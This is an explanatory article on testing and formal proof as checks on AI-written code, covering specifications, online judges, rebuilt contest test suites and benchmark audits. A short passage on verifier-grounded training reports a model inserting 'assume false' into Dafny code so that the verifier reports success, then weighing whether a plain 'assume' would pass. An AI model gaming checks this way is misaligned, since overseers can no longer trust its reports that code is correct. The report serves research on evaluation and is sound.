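# Testing and formal proof as checks on machine-generated code

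## What it means for a program to be correct, and two ways to check

Software testing and formal verification are the two main ways of finding out whether a program does what it should. A tester runs the program on chosen inputs and compares each output with the expected one. In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program meets a written specification on every input. Developers now use both methods, which are decades older than language models, to check the code those models write.

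A program is functionally correct if it gives a right output for every permitted input. Speed and memory use are separate requirements, so a program that takes an hour to find the largest of ten numbers can still be functionally correct. Writers on AI coding often use the term more loosely. IBM's *What is HumanEval?*, an explainer on a well-known coding benchmark, describes unit tests (short automatic checks of a single function) as verifying functional correctness. Strictly, passing such tests is only evidence of functional correctness, because even a very small program can pass its tests and still give wrong outputs for many other inputs.

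### One task, two programs

The task is to return the largest number in a non-empty list of whole numbers. A right solution in Python:

```python
def largest(a):
    m = a[0]
    for x in a:
        if x > m:
            m = x
    return m
```

The program takes the first number as its running maximum, `m`, goes through the list, and replaces `m` whenever a larger number turns up. Now change one line:

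```python
def largest_wrong(a):
    m = 0
    for x in a:
        if x > m:
            m = x
    return m
```

Starting `m` at 0 gives the right answer when the list contains a number that is zero or above, because `m` then finishes at the largest number. But if every number is negative, none exceeds 0, and the program returns 0, which is not in the list. For [-3, -1, -2], the right answer is -1.

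Suppose a tester writes three tests:

- [3, 1, 2] should give 3
- [5, 3, 7] should give 7
- [-4, 0, 9, -1] should give 9

The wrong program passes all of them. The last test includes negative numbers, so a colleague glancing over the suite could easily believe that it covers them. Adding [-3, -1, -2] would expose the bug, but somebody has to think of it. Long lists of random numbers rarely expose it. If each number is as likely to be negative as not, a list of 20 numbers is entirely negative about once in a million draws ($2^{-20}$). Short lists expose the bug far more often, and a list of one number does so half the time.

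In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...", a line programmers still repeat. He drew this conclusion from the example of a circuit in his university's machine that multiplied two 27-bit integers. The obvious way to check the circuit was to try every pair, but there are $2^{54}$ pairs. At some tens of microseconds each, the trial would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform almost none of those multiplications in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones it would need, so all of them had to be right.

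The list task is even harder to test completely. There are $2^{96}$ possible lists of just three 32-bit numbers, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about two and a half trillion years. Dijkstra's line has an exception when there are few enough possible inputs to try them all. A complete test would then be as good as a proof, as Brucker notes in *Dijkstra's Aircraft*, but there are usually too many inputs.

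To get around this problem, Dijkstra stopped treating the program as a black box. *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (Dijkstra, 1970), from July of the same year, describes studying a program's internal structure until one can see that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well", which is already the idea of a proof.

### Writing down what "right" means

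A proof needs an exact statement to prove. For a program, that statement is its specification, which consists of a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition defines which inputs the program must handle, and the postcondition defines which outputs are correct for them. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) credit the theory to Tony Hoare's 1969 work. They credit Bertrand Meyer, who called the pair a contract in 1992, with bringing it into everyday software development. They also use the largest-number task to illustrate a specification.

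In words, the precondition is that the list is not empty. The postcondition is that the result is in the list and no element of the list exceeds it. In symbols, with $a$ for the list, $|a|$ for its length and $r$ for the result:

$$\text{Precondition:}\quad |a| > 0$$

$$\text{Postcondition:}\quad r \in a \;\wedge\; \forall x \in a.\; x \le r$$

Here $\in$ means "is in", $\wedge$ means "and", and $\forall$ means "for every". The precondition excludes empty lists because they have no largest number, and *Loop invariants* (2012) gives the same reason for this clause. On an empty list, the right program crashes and the wrong one returns 0, but neither behaviour violates the specification, since it doesn't cover that case.

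Only one answer can satisfy the postcondition. Suppose $r$ and $s$ both satisfy it. Since $r$ is in the list and nothing in the list exceeds $s$, $r \le s$. By the same reasoning $s \le r$, so $r = s$. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, an example file for Dafny (a programming language with a built-in proof checker), includes this result as a lemma. Dafny proves it without help from the programmer.

A specification can be written as ordinary code instead of mathematical notation. Prasetya and colleagues write the same precondition and postcondition as two one-line Python functions that return true or false. A tester can run the postcondition on the program's output for any input without working out the expected answer first, so a specification is useful even to people who never intend to prove anything.

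A proof that a program $F$ meets this specification would establish:

$$\forall a.\; |a| > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; F(a) \in a \;\wedge\; \forall x \in a.\; x \le F(a)$$

The three tests check the program on only three lists, while the formula covers every list, including [-3, -1, -2] and others that nobody thought to try. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, stresses that a proof that the program satisfies such a formula comes from analysing the program, without needing to run it.

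In the right program, the running maximum starts as an element of the list and only another element ever replaces it, so the result is in the list. After each step, the running maximum is at least as large as every number checked so far. A statement like this, which holds before and after every pass of the loop, is called a loop invariant. By the end, the program has checked the whole list, so no element exceeds the result. The same reasoning shows that no element exceeds the wrong program's result either. But it doesn't show that the result is in the list, because the bug on the first line starts the running maximum at 0, which may not be in the list.

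All of this depends on the specification being correct. Dafny's introductory guide says that Dafny proves the code matches its annotations, "assuming they are correct."

### Two ways for a check to be wrong

A false acceptance occurs when a check passes a wrong program, and a false rejection when it fails a right one. The three tests falsely accept the program that starts at 0. If the tester had added [-3, -1, -2] but carelessly written -3 as the expected answer, the right program would return -1 and be falsely rejected. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, found a similar mistake in a collection of small Dafny tasks, where a test gave the cube of 5 as 25.

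Both errors can also occur in proof, and the specification is one source of them. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, say that a specification should be sound, meaning that every right program satisfies it, and complete, meaning that no wrong program does. An unsound specification is too strong, and an incomplete one is too weak.

Take the postcondition above and drop "the result is in the list". What remains is:

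$$\forall x \in a.\; x \le r$$

The right program still satisfies this, so the specification is still sound. The wrong program also satisfies it, because its running maximum starts at 0, never goes down, and ends at least as large as every number in the list. So does a program that adds up the absolute values of the numbers. The specification is now incomplete, and a proof checker would accept a valid proof that the wrong program satisfies it.

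This omission is easy to make. A course file from the University of Utah gives exactly this postcondition to its `Max` method. The omission does no harm there, because the code is right and the method that calls `Max` needs only an upper bound, but the program that starts at 0 would also satisfy the specification. Lahiri found the same gap in a specification that human reviewers had labelled strong. It was for the largest difference between any two elements of a list, and it required the result to be at least as large as every difference but not to be one of them.

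Keeping "the result is in the list" but dropping "no element exceeds it" is no better. Prasetya and colleagues point out that a program that returns the smallest element would then pass.

An unsound specification can be just as hard to notice. One example is "the result is in the list and is greater than every other element". For the list [7, 7], the correct program returns 7, which is not greater than the other 7. The correct program therefore violates the specification, so there is no valid proof that it meets it.

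The two faults can also occur together. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task to find the maximum of a list, where the postcondition requires only that the result be non-negative. This postcondition is incomplete because a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] satisfies it. If the list may hold negative numbers, the postcondition is also unsound, because it rules out -1, the correct answer for [-3, -1, -2].

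Mistakes in the precondition work the other way round. Making the precondition stronger makes the whole specification weaker, because the program has fewer inputs to handle. If the precondition required at least one number that is zero or above, the program that starts at 0 would satisfy the specification. Deleting the precondition makes the specification too strong. The program would then have to return an element of the empty list, which is impossible, so no program, including the right one, would satisfy the specification.

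The vocabulary varies between research papers. In *VERINA*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) call a specification "sound" if it admits only correct programs and "complete" if it admits every correct program. Xie and colleagues use the two words the other way round. Prasetya and colleagues call a postcondition "full" if it accepts every right output and rejects every wrong one, and "partial" if it accepts every right output along with some wrong ones.

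False rejection can occur even when the program and specification are both correct, because the software may be unable to find or check a proof of a true statement. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that a correct program may fail to verify because it lacks strong enough invariants or helper lemmas. A programmer's forum question, *assertion violation when verifying max function in dafny*, gives an example on this task. The program was correct and its postcondition contained both required clauses, but Dafny reported an error on a line at the end asserting that the largest of 40 and 10 is 40. The reply attributed the failure to the way Dafny handles "for every" and "there exists".

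A failure means something different under each method. A failed test identifies an input on which the program is wrong, provided the expected output was right. Vojdani (2026), in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, lists such concrete counterexamples as the evidence that testing produces, and machine-checkable proofs as the evidence that formal verification produces. A failed proof attempt may leave the programmer unsure whether to fix the program, the specification or the proof.

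### When a model writes the code

None of these definitions depends on who wrote the program, but a language model can produce programs faster than people can read them. Ye and colleagues warn that the human review needed to fix its mistakes can become a bottleneck. Meyer worries most about flawed programs that seem right, and he repeats a calculation that goes back to Dijkstra's notes. If a system has a thousand modules and each is 99.9% likely to be correct, independently of the rest, the whole system has about a 37% chance of being correct. When people read less of the code, automatic checks have to catch more of the errors.

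The same check may also have been used to produce the program. Developers can generate many programs with a model and keep those that pass, or train the model with a reward for passing. Under the three tests above, the program that starts at 0 would earn the same reward as the correct one, so the training would not favour the correct one. Proof checkers can have the same problem. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reproduces an episode in which a model submitted a Dafny program containing `assume false`, an instruction to take a contradiction as given, from which any statement follows. The verifier reported success, but a separate audit found the instruction and rejected the program, and the submission scored -3. In its next round of reasoning, the model described the required postcondition as impossible to satisfy for all inputs, then considered whether an ordinary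 `assume` might still be allowed.

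## How an online judge tests a program, and how its tests are rebuilt for benchmarks

Much of the evidence on how often tests give wrong results comes from competitive programming, in which people race to solve algorithm problems. They send their programs to an online judge, a website that compiles each program, runs it on hidden tests under time and memory limits, and returns a verdict. Codeforces, AtCoder and LeetCode are among the best known. Researchers take the problems for many AI coding benchmarks from these sites, but they usually can't get the hidden tests, so they build their own.

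### From upload to verdict

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a medium-difficulty Codeforces problem called Backspace. The program receives two strings of letters. A typist goes through the first string and, at each letter, either types it or presses Backspace, which deletes the last letter still on the screen. The program must print YES if the typist can end up with the second string, and NO otherwise. Starting from "ababa", the typist can reach "ba" by pressing Backspace in place of the first and fourth letters, but cannot reach "bb". Each string can be up to 100,000 letters long, and the program has two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory. Contestants see a few example tests in the problem statement but not the rest.

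Suppose a contestant submits a program that tries every combination of typing and Backspace. A string of $n$ letters has $2^n$ combinations, or 32 for "ababa". The program always gets the right answer eventually, so it is functionally correct.

The judge first compiles the program. Compiler settings can change a verdict, so Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, copied Codeforces's settings exactly, including its Windows compilers and 256-megabyte stack (the memory a program uses for nested function calls).

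Next, the judge runs the program on the hidden tests. Under the *ACM competition rules* of one university judge, the tests run in order until one fails, and the contestant learns the verdict and the number of the failing test. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, list the usual verdicts:

- Accepted: the program passed every test within both limits
- Wrong Answer: it gave a wrong output on at least one test
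- Time Limit Exceeded: it ran too long on at least one test
- Memory Limit Exceeded: it used too much memory on at least one test
- Runtime Error: it crashed, for example by dividing by zero

The program that tries every combination passes the examples, where no string has more than six letters. But a string of 60 letters has about $10^{18}$ combinations, so the judge returns Time Limit Exceeded on the first long test. A program that compares the two strings backwards from their last letters needs only one pass, and the judge accepts it.

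The judge runs a small program called a checker to decide whether an output is right. For Backspace, the checker only has to compare two words, ignoring capitals as the problem statement specifies. For decimal answers, it usually allows a small error, such as one part in a million. About a quarter of Codeforces problems have several right answers, according to *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). One standard task is to put jobs in an order that respects rules such as "job 3 before job 5". Ten jobs with no rules between them have 3.6 million valid orders, far too many to store for every test. So the checker reads the input and the program's output and looks for a broken rule, much as a tester could run the postcondition of the largest-number task on any output.

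### Tests that users add

The people who set a problem write its first tests, and on Codeforces other users add more by "hacking". In some contests, a contestant who has locked in a solution can read other people's programs and submit an input designed to break one. Shi and colleagues give three conditions for a successful hack: the input obeys the problem's constraints, the official solution passes on it, and the target program fails. The list [-3, -1, -2] would successfully hack the program that finds the largest number in a list by starting at 0.

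Codeforces later introduced "uphacking", which lets users in its top division attack any solution, including official ones, for a week after almost any contest. The judge automatically adds the input from each successful hack to the problem's tests and runs later submissions on it. Previously, users asked in the comments for extra tests, and the problem's writers or coordinators added them by hand.

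The result is a community test suite, and some of its inputs exist only because somebody wrote a particular bug and somebody else spotted it. The suite also changes over time, so a program that the judge accepted during a contest might fail if resubmitted a month later.

### Why researchers rebuild the tests

Codeforces displays tests once a contest is over, but Li and colleagues report that it cuts off any longer than about 400 characters. That removes the large inputs, which are the most likely to catch slow programs. LeetCode does not publish its full tests either. Researchers could submit model-written programs to the judge itself, but Codeforces prohibits crawlers on its judging interface and limits how often users can submit, according to *AetherCode* (2025), a paper introducing a benchmark of contest problems. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) also describes the judge as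 far too slow for training, where a model may write hundreds of programs per problem.

Some contest organisers publish their official tests. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *OJBench*, a benchmark of 232 problems from such contests, but dropped problems that needed special checkers because these were often unavailable and hard to write. Model scores fell as the researchers applied more of the official tests, so a smaller suite would have overstated the models' ability.

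In an influential early attempt to rebuild tests, Li and colleagues at DeepMind made the CodeContests dataset for AlphaCode, a system that writes contest programs. They could collect only about 12 tests per problem. To check the quality of these tests, they inspected one accepted program for each of 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved, and found that 62% of the programs were wrong.

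They then made more tests by randomly mutating existing inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or swapping two characters. They ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They also removed evaluation problems that still had too few tests. When they repeated the inspection, with about 200 tests per problem, the share of wrong programs had fallen to 4%, or two out of 50. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%, but the improvement is far too large to be chance.

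In 2024, researchers ran the dataset's tests on its own list of correct solutions. For 35 of the 122 test problems with Python 3 solutions, some solutions listed as correct failed. The researchers traced these false rejections to two causes. Some problems allow several right outputs, but the dataset had no special checkers and accepted only one. Also, some mutated inputs broke the problem's rules, such as by including a zero where the problem statement requires a positive number. A correct program may crash on such an input, as the largest-number program does on an empty list.

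Wang and colleagues checked all 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests and found that only 67.1% had valid inputs. Agreement among 30 correct solutions does not rule out an invalid input if all 30 handle it the same way.

### Generator, validator and checker

Wang and colleagues at ByteDance and Peking University built CodeContests+, a new version of the dataset, to fix both faults. A language model writes a generator, a validator and a checker for each problem.

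The generator is a short program that a language model writes to produce inputs, including ones too large for the model to type out, such as a graph with a million points. Before writing the generator, the model lists the problem's constraints and the mistakes contestants are likely to make. It also supplies about 20 commands for running the generator, each specifying a kind of input, from small cases to very large ones. Running every command once gives about 25 tests per problem, and running each five times with different random seeds gives about 98.

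Zhou and colleagues combine small inputs that cover every possibility, random and extreme inputs, and inputs built to make slow algorithms run out of time. To build HardTests, a dataset of 26,600 problems from 13 judges, He and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe flawed solutions to each problem and then write generators for inputs that would break them. If a problem had only a few possible answers, such as YES and NO, the model wrote a separate generator for each answer, since random inputs might nearly all have the same one. The model calls cost an average of 23 cents per problem.

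The validator reads an input and reports any constraint the input breaks. In CodeContests+, these reports go back to the model, which corrects the generator until every input passes. Since the validator may also contain mistakes, Wang and colleagues run it on the example inputs from the problem statement, which it must accept. This catches some validators that are too strict, but not those that overlook a constraint. Zhou and colleagues test for both errors. Their model writes three candidate validators and 40 test inputs, 10 valid and 30 that narrowly break a constraint. They keep the candidate that classifies the most inputs correctly.

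Mistakes still get through. Shi and colleagues describe a problem about memory blocks of size $2^b$, where the statement allowed values of $b$ from 0 to 29 but the validator required 1 to 60. No test could include a block of size 1, so a program that mishandled such blocks might pass. In another problem, about a social network, the statement capped friendships at 100,000 but the validator allowed about two million. A correct program fast enough for 100,000 could run out of time on a larger test and be wrongly rejected. People make these mistakes too. Wang and colleagues mention an incorrect test in the 2007 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the main university competition.

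Each input also needs a correct output, which the datasets get from solutions already known to be correct. He and colleagues run up to eight human-written solutions, look for two that agree on more than 90% of the inputs, and use the outputs on which those two agree. They had to drop about a third of the problems they had collected because those had no known solution.

Of the problems that He and colleagues used, 25.4% needed a special checker, close to the estimate for Codeforces. A checker that is too strict causes false rejections, and one that is too loose causes false acceptances. Shi and colleagues found a checker that was too loose in CodeContests+, for a problem that asks for a phone number divided by hyphens into groups of two or three digits. The output may contain only digits and hyphens, but the checker deleted all spaces before examining it, so it would accept "12 3-45" for the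 number 12345.

### Scoring a suite against users' programs

To measure the quality of a rebuilt suite, researchers run it on programs that have already been through the original judge and treat the judge's verdicts as the truth. They then calculate the true positive rate (TPR) and the true negative rate (TNR):

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{right programs that the suite accepts}}{\text{all right programs}}$$

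$$\text{TNR} = \frac{\text{wrong programs that the suite rejects}}{\text{all wrong programs}}$$

Suppose a test suite accepts 96 of 100 correct programs and 14 of 100 incorrect ones. Its true positive rate (TPR) is 96%, so it falsely rejects 4% of correct programs. Its true negative rate (TNR) is 86%, so it falsely accepts 14% of incorrect programs. Neither rate is much use alone, since a suite that rejected every program would have a TNR of 100%.

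AlphaCode's 62% and 4% instead measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong. In this example, that share is 14 out of 110, or about 13%, and it would be higher if fewer of the programs tested had been correct.

Wang and colleagues calculated both rates for 10,166 problems, using 1.72 million programs, with up to 100 right and 100 wrong ones per problem. For more than 4,000 of the problems, the old CodeContests tests accepted at most 10% of the right programs and rejected at least 90% of the wrong ones, because they rejected nearly every program. The largest version of CodeContests+ had almost twice as many problems on which both rates reached 90% as CodeContests did. Even the smallest version, with a quarter as many tests per problem as CodeContests, had over 80% more such problems. Valid inputs and proper checkers evidently mattered more than the number of tests.

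Two other groups have compared several test suites on the same programs. Zhou and colleagues used 7,538 problems and 195,988 human submissions, half of them correct. Shi and colleagues used 2,000 problems, half with a standard checker and half with a special one. The table gives their results as error rates in percent. In cells with two numbers, the first is for standard checkers and the second for special checkers. TACO is a dataset whose test inputs come directly from a language model, without a generator.

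| Test suite | False acceptance, 7,538 problems | False rejection, 7,538 problems | False acceptance, 2,000 problems | False rejection, 2,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7 | 46.3 | 23.7 / 22.3 | 1.0 / 15.3 |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6 | 31.6 | 14.3 / 16.0 | 4.0 / 3.4 |
| TACO | 11.5 | 26.9 | 16.3 / 14.5 | 3.5 / 17.3 |
| HardTests | 12.1 | 25.8 | 20.8 / 24.6 | 1.7 / 13.4 |
| AutoCode | 3.7 | 14.1 | – | – |
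| CodeHacker | – | – | 3.7 / 4.0 | 4.1 / 3.6 |

The two comparisons disagree widely about the same suites, partly because Shi and colleagues removed invalid inputs from every suite before scoring it and used their own corrected checkers on the problems that needed special ones. These changes would reduce false rejections. Removing invalid inputs would also increase false acceptances, because an invalid input can make wrong programs fail as well as right ones, and each wrong program that fails is counted as a correct rejection.

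But that can't be the whole explanation. CodeContests+ had almost no invalid inputs to remove (about 0.3%), yet its false rejection rate is 31.6% in one comparison and about 4% in the other. Shi and colleagues tested only C++ programs, with Codeforces' own compiler settings, so the remaining difference may come from programming languages, machines or time limits. Until the cause is known, a single error rate quoted for one of these datasets may be unreliable.

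AutoCode did much better on 720 recent Codeforces problems, where Zhou and colleagues used a newer model to write the tests and scored them on programs written by language models. The tests accepted 1.3% of the wrong programs and rejected 1.2% of the right ones. The researchers could not run the older methods on these problems because the test-generating code for those methods was not public.

The CodeHacker row comes from automating the Codeforces hack. Shi and colleagues found about 6,000 cases in which the CodeContests+ tests and the official verdict disagreed about a program. They targeted programs that the tests accepted but the official judge had rejected. For each target, a language model reads the code, runs small experiments on it, and writes a generator for an input that should make it fail. The best model they tried, DeepSeek V3.2, broke 64.8% of its targets, but only 23.8% with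 step-by-step reasoning switched off. Adding the hacks to CodeContests+ raised the TNR from about 85% to 96%.

The true positive rate (TPR), the share of "correct" programs that pass the new tests, fell by about 0.2 percentage points. "Correct" here means only that a program passed an earlier test suite. Shi and colleagues argue that the new tests exposed bugs in programs that the official judge had wrongly accepted. They may well be right, since expert programmers inspected 600 of the hacks and found every one valid. But the drop alone can't confirm this, because faulty tests would lower the TPR in the same way.

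*AetherCode* reports a TPR and a TNR of 100% on a benchmark of 456 problems from major school and university contests, with more than 30,000 human solutions. Its makers generated tests automatically, then recruited 67 competitive programmers to write extra tests that would fail the wrong solutions that still passed. The 100% is less impressive than it sounds because the experts wrote their tests against the same programs used for scoring. A new program may have a bug that none of the collected ones had. The makers knew this and had a team of ICPC gold medallists review the tests for every problem. The same caution probably applies to CodeHacker's 96%.

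Errors are also more common on harder problems. He and colleagues measured precision, the share of accepted programs that are right, for programs written by a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. With the HardTests suite, precision was 95% on the easiest problems but 56% on the hardest group. On the hardest group, it was 18% with TACO and 11% with CodeContests. Part of the decline is unavoidable, since a small model rarely solves hard problems, so most of what it submits is wrong. But the choice of test inputs also made a large difference. With only the inputs GPT-4o wrote directly, precision on the hardest group was 8%. Adding inputs from ordinary generators raised it to 48%, and adding inputs aimed at flawed solutions raised it to 56%, while the TPR stayed at 95% throughout.

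Better tests seem to help somewhat when they supply the reward in training. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on each version of CodeContests, and the new tests raised its score on medium problems in another benchmark from 78.6% to 81.2%. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues trained a smaller model on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own, called HardTests, and evaluated it on 105 other problems. With one attempt per problem, the HardTests version solved about one more problem than the untrained model, which could easily be luck. With ten attempts, it solved 68 problems, against 60 for the TACO version and 59 for the untrained model.

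### Right answers that come too slowly

AlphaCode's 4% counts only the accepted programs that gave wrong outputs. Of the 50 accepted programs that Li and colleagues inspected after adding tests, 46% were either wrong or too slow for the problem's limits. So about 42% gave right outputs but should have failed because they were too slow.

Accepting a program that is too slow is a separate kind of false acceptance, which even a perfect proof of functional correctness would not prevent. The judge's labels don't distinguish slow programs from wrong ones, because researchers count a program that exceeds the time limit as wrong when they calculate the true negative rate (TNR).

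Random tests are particularly bad at catching slow programs. He and colleagues give the example of adding up the distances from every point in a tree to its root. A tree is a network in which every point except the root hangs from one other point. A naive program walks from each point to the root separately, which takes about $n \times d$ steps for $n$ points at a typical depth of $d$. In a random tree, $d$ grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so 100,000 points need about a million steps and the program finishes almost at once. The same program needs about five billion steps if the points form a single long chain, but someone has to think of adding that test, as with the all-negative list.

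The problem is worse for machine-written code, at least for the models that He and colleagues tested. Of the incorrect programs written by three language models, 30.0% exceeded the time limit, compared with 14.9% of those written by people. Models have also been worse at writing tests that catch slow programs than tests that catch wrong answers. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) found this gap in all 15 models it compared. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 20.9 on slow programs and 42.0 on programs that gave wrong answers.

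Newer methods may have narrowed this gap. When Zhou and colleagues removed AutoCode's generator of inputs meant to catch slow programs, the false acceptance rate on the 720 recent problems rose only from 1.3% to 1.4%. The large and extreme inputs from the other generators probably caught most of the slow programs anyway.

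## Why a program that passes its tests can still be wrong

The error rates in the last section describe test suites run on large collections of programs. The probability that a single program is wrong after passing its tests depends on the tests, but also on who wrote the program and how many attempts came before it.

### How many random tests it takes

Suppose a program gives a wrong output on a share $e$ of inputs, and a tester draws $k$ inputs at random, each independently of the others. One test misses the bug with probability $1-e$. Because the draws are independent, these probabilities multiply:

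$$P(\text{all } k \text{ tests pass}) = (1-e)^k$$

Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, take a program that fails on one input in 10,000. With 1,000 tests, $(1-0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.905$, so the program has about a 90% chance of passing them all. Bringing that chance down to 5% takes

$$k = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.0001)} \approx 30{,}000$$

tests. When $e$ is small, the number needed is about $3/e$, so a bug ten times rarer needs ten times as many tests.

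The value of $e$ depends on both the program and how the tester draws the inputs. The largest-number program that starts at 0 fails on half of all random one-number lists, so five such tests catch it 97% of the time. It almost never fails on random lists of 20 numbers, so the tester needs about 3.1 million of those tests for a 95% chance of catching it.

Some bugs occur only on inputs outside the range that testers draw from. The binary search in Java's standard library used to find the middle of an array by adding two positions and halving the sum. The sum overflowed on arrays of about a billion elements. Amrollahi and colleagues note that the bug survived for nearly a decade because nobody's test arrays were large enough. For those tests $e$ was zero, so running more of them would not have exposed the bug.

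### Choosing the inputs instead

The formula applies only to random draws. A programmer who suspects trouble with negative numbers can try [-3, -1, -2] and catch the bug with one test. Hacks on Codeforces work the same way, since the attacker reads the program before writing the input. As Amrollahi and colleagues put it, chosen tests raise the effective $e$ for known kinds of bug. They can also catch a bug that nobody has thought of, but only by chance.

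A tester can try every input up to some size. An adder for two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and a computer can test them all almost instantly. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses such an adder as an example of a task whose requirement and inputs people can write down completely, if they care only about the sums and not, say, timing or power use.

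Lists have no such limit, but testing every small one is still worthwhile. There are 155 non-empty lists of up to three whole numbers between -2 and 2, and one of them, [-1], exposes the error in the program that starts at 0. Many bugs show up on some tiny input, but the Java bug does not, so a program that passes on every small input may still fail on a large one.

### How far to trust an accepted program

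The formula gives the chance that a particular wrong program passes. The chance that a program is wrong, given that it has passed, also depends on how many of the submitted programs were right. If that share is $p$, then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{(1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}{p\,\text{TPR} + (1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}$$

where TPR and TNR are the shares of right programs accepted and wrong programs rejected. Take a suite with a TPR of 0.98 and a TNR of 0.90, and give it 1,000 programs:

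| Share of programs that are right | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 588 | 40 | 6% |
| 20% | 196 | 80 | 29% |
| 5% | 49 | 95 | 66% |

The test suite is the same in every row, but a program that passes it is very probably right if a strong programmer wrote it and more likely wrong than right if a weak one did. The same effect occurs in screening for a rare disease, when most of the positive results turn out to be false.

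Suppose a developer lets a model try up to 20 times and keeps the first program that passes the tests. If 5% of the model's attempts are right, each attempt has a 14.4% chance of passing, so at least one program passes on about 96% of such tasks. But only 34% of the programs kept are right. A developer who relied on the tests would report solving nearly all of the tasks after solving about a third of them.

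If the model cannot solve a task, each wrong attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, so there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes. Retrying also uses most of its attempts on hard tasks, because easy ones pass early, and hard tasks are where a passing program is most likely to be wrong. When only 5% of attempts are right, the test suite would have to reject about 99.7% of wrong programs to bring the share of wrong programs among those that pass back down to 6%.

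These figures assume that the attempts are independent. In practice, a model may repeat the same mistake, and the suite will then catch it every time or never. Retrying would do less harm than calculated on tasks where the suite catches the mistake, and more on tasks where it doesn't.

### What audits of the benchmarks found

HumanEval, an early coding benchmark, has 164 short Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the average to 764.1 with a tool called EvalPlus. For each task, they asked ChatGPT for about 30 difficult inputs, then made about 1,000 more by automatically altering those, for example by repeating an item in a list. They compared each program's outputs with those of a reference solution. They also wrote preconditions for 83 of the tasks to discard inputs those tasks did not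 allow.

On the larger test suite, 20 of GPT-4's 145 passing programs failed, which lowered its score from 88.4% to 76.2%. One task was to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a Python set, which does not keep the order. It passed the original tests because the numbers in them happened to come out sorted anyway. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the old tests beat it on the new ones. The researchers also found faults in 18 of the benchmark's own reference solutions, including one that rejected 31 December as an invalid date because of missing brackets.

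Later audits looked at SWE-bench, in which a model must fix real problems reported in open-source Python projects. Its graders apply the model's patch (its changes to the code) and run the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) compared 251 patches that had passed these tests, all written by an agent built on GPT-4, with the developers' fixes. They judged that 78 (31%) had passed only because the tests were weak. Of these, 32 were incorrect, 37 were incomplete, and nine changed different files or functions from the developers' fix. For another 82 patches, the problem report or its comments gave away the solution. Excluding both groups cut the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%.

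A copied solution can be correct, so the 31% is a better measure of false acceptance than the fall in the score. But the 31% still depends on the auditors' judgement. Their example of an incorrect fix is a patch that reverses a dictionary's keys, where the developers had reversed the dictionary itself. In Python, both give the keys in reverse order, so the patch may well have been right.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for weak tests by having GPT-4o generate extra ones from the problem report and the code. They ran the new tests on both the developers' patch and the agent's. When the results differed, two of the researchers examined the case by hand. One task asked for a curve-fitting function that could handle missing data in its inputs, x and y. In the original test, both inputs had missing data. An agent's patch passed that test but stopped with an error when only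 x had missing data.

The researchers found 36 tasks with inadequate tests in Lite and Verified, two overlapping selections from SWE-bench. On the affected tasks, 28.4% of the passing patches in Lite and 15.7% in Verified were wrong. These rates would be lower across the whole benchmark, since they cover only tasks with known gaps in their tests. But Verified contained 26 of the inadequate tasks, even though 93 professional developers had already screened it by hand.

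Yu and colleagues also found errors in the program that reads the test logs, which had sometimes recorded a stray message as the name of a test. Correcting both problems exposed 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as passing. The corrections changed 18 of 44 rankings on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified, although the leading agent's score on Verified dropped only from 55.0% to 53.6%. The method needs a passing patch to compare with the developers' own, so it cannot find gaps in the tests for tasks where no agent's patch has passed.

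An audit from October 2026 found more tasks that could fail correct programs than tasks that could pass wrong ones. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, and repaired or removed 480 of them. Going by their categories, 403 of the 480 had faults that could make correct solutions fail, such as tests for behaviour the instructions never mention. Another 56 had tests that missed part of the change or instructions that gave too much away. One of these tasks was to add a cache, which stores results for reuse, and a version whose "save" function did nothing and whose "read" function always returned false passed the tests.

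### Whose mistakes the tests catch

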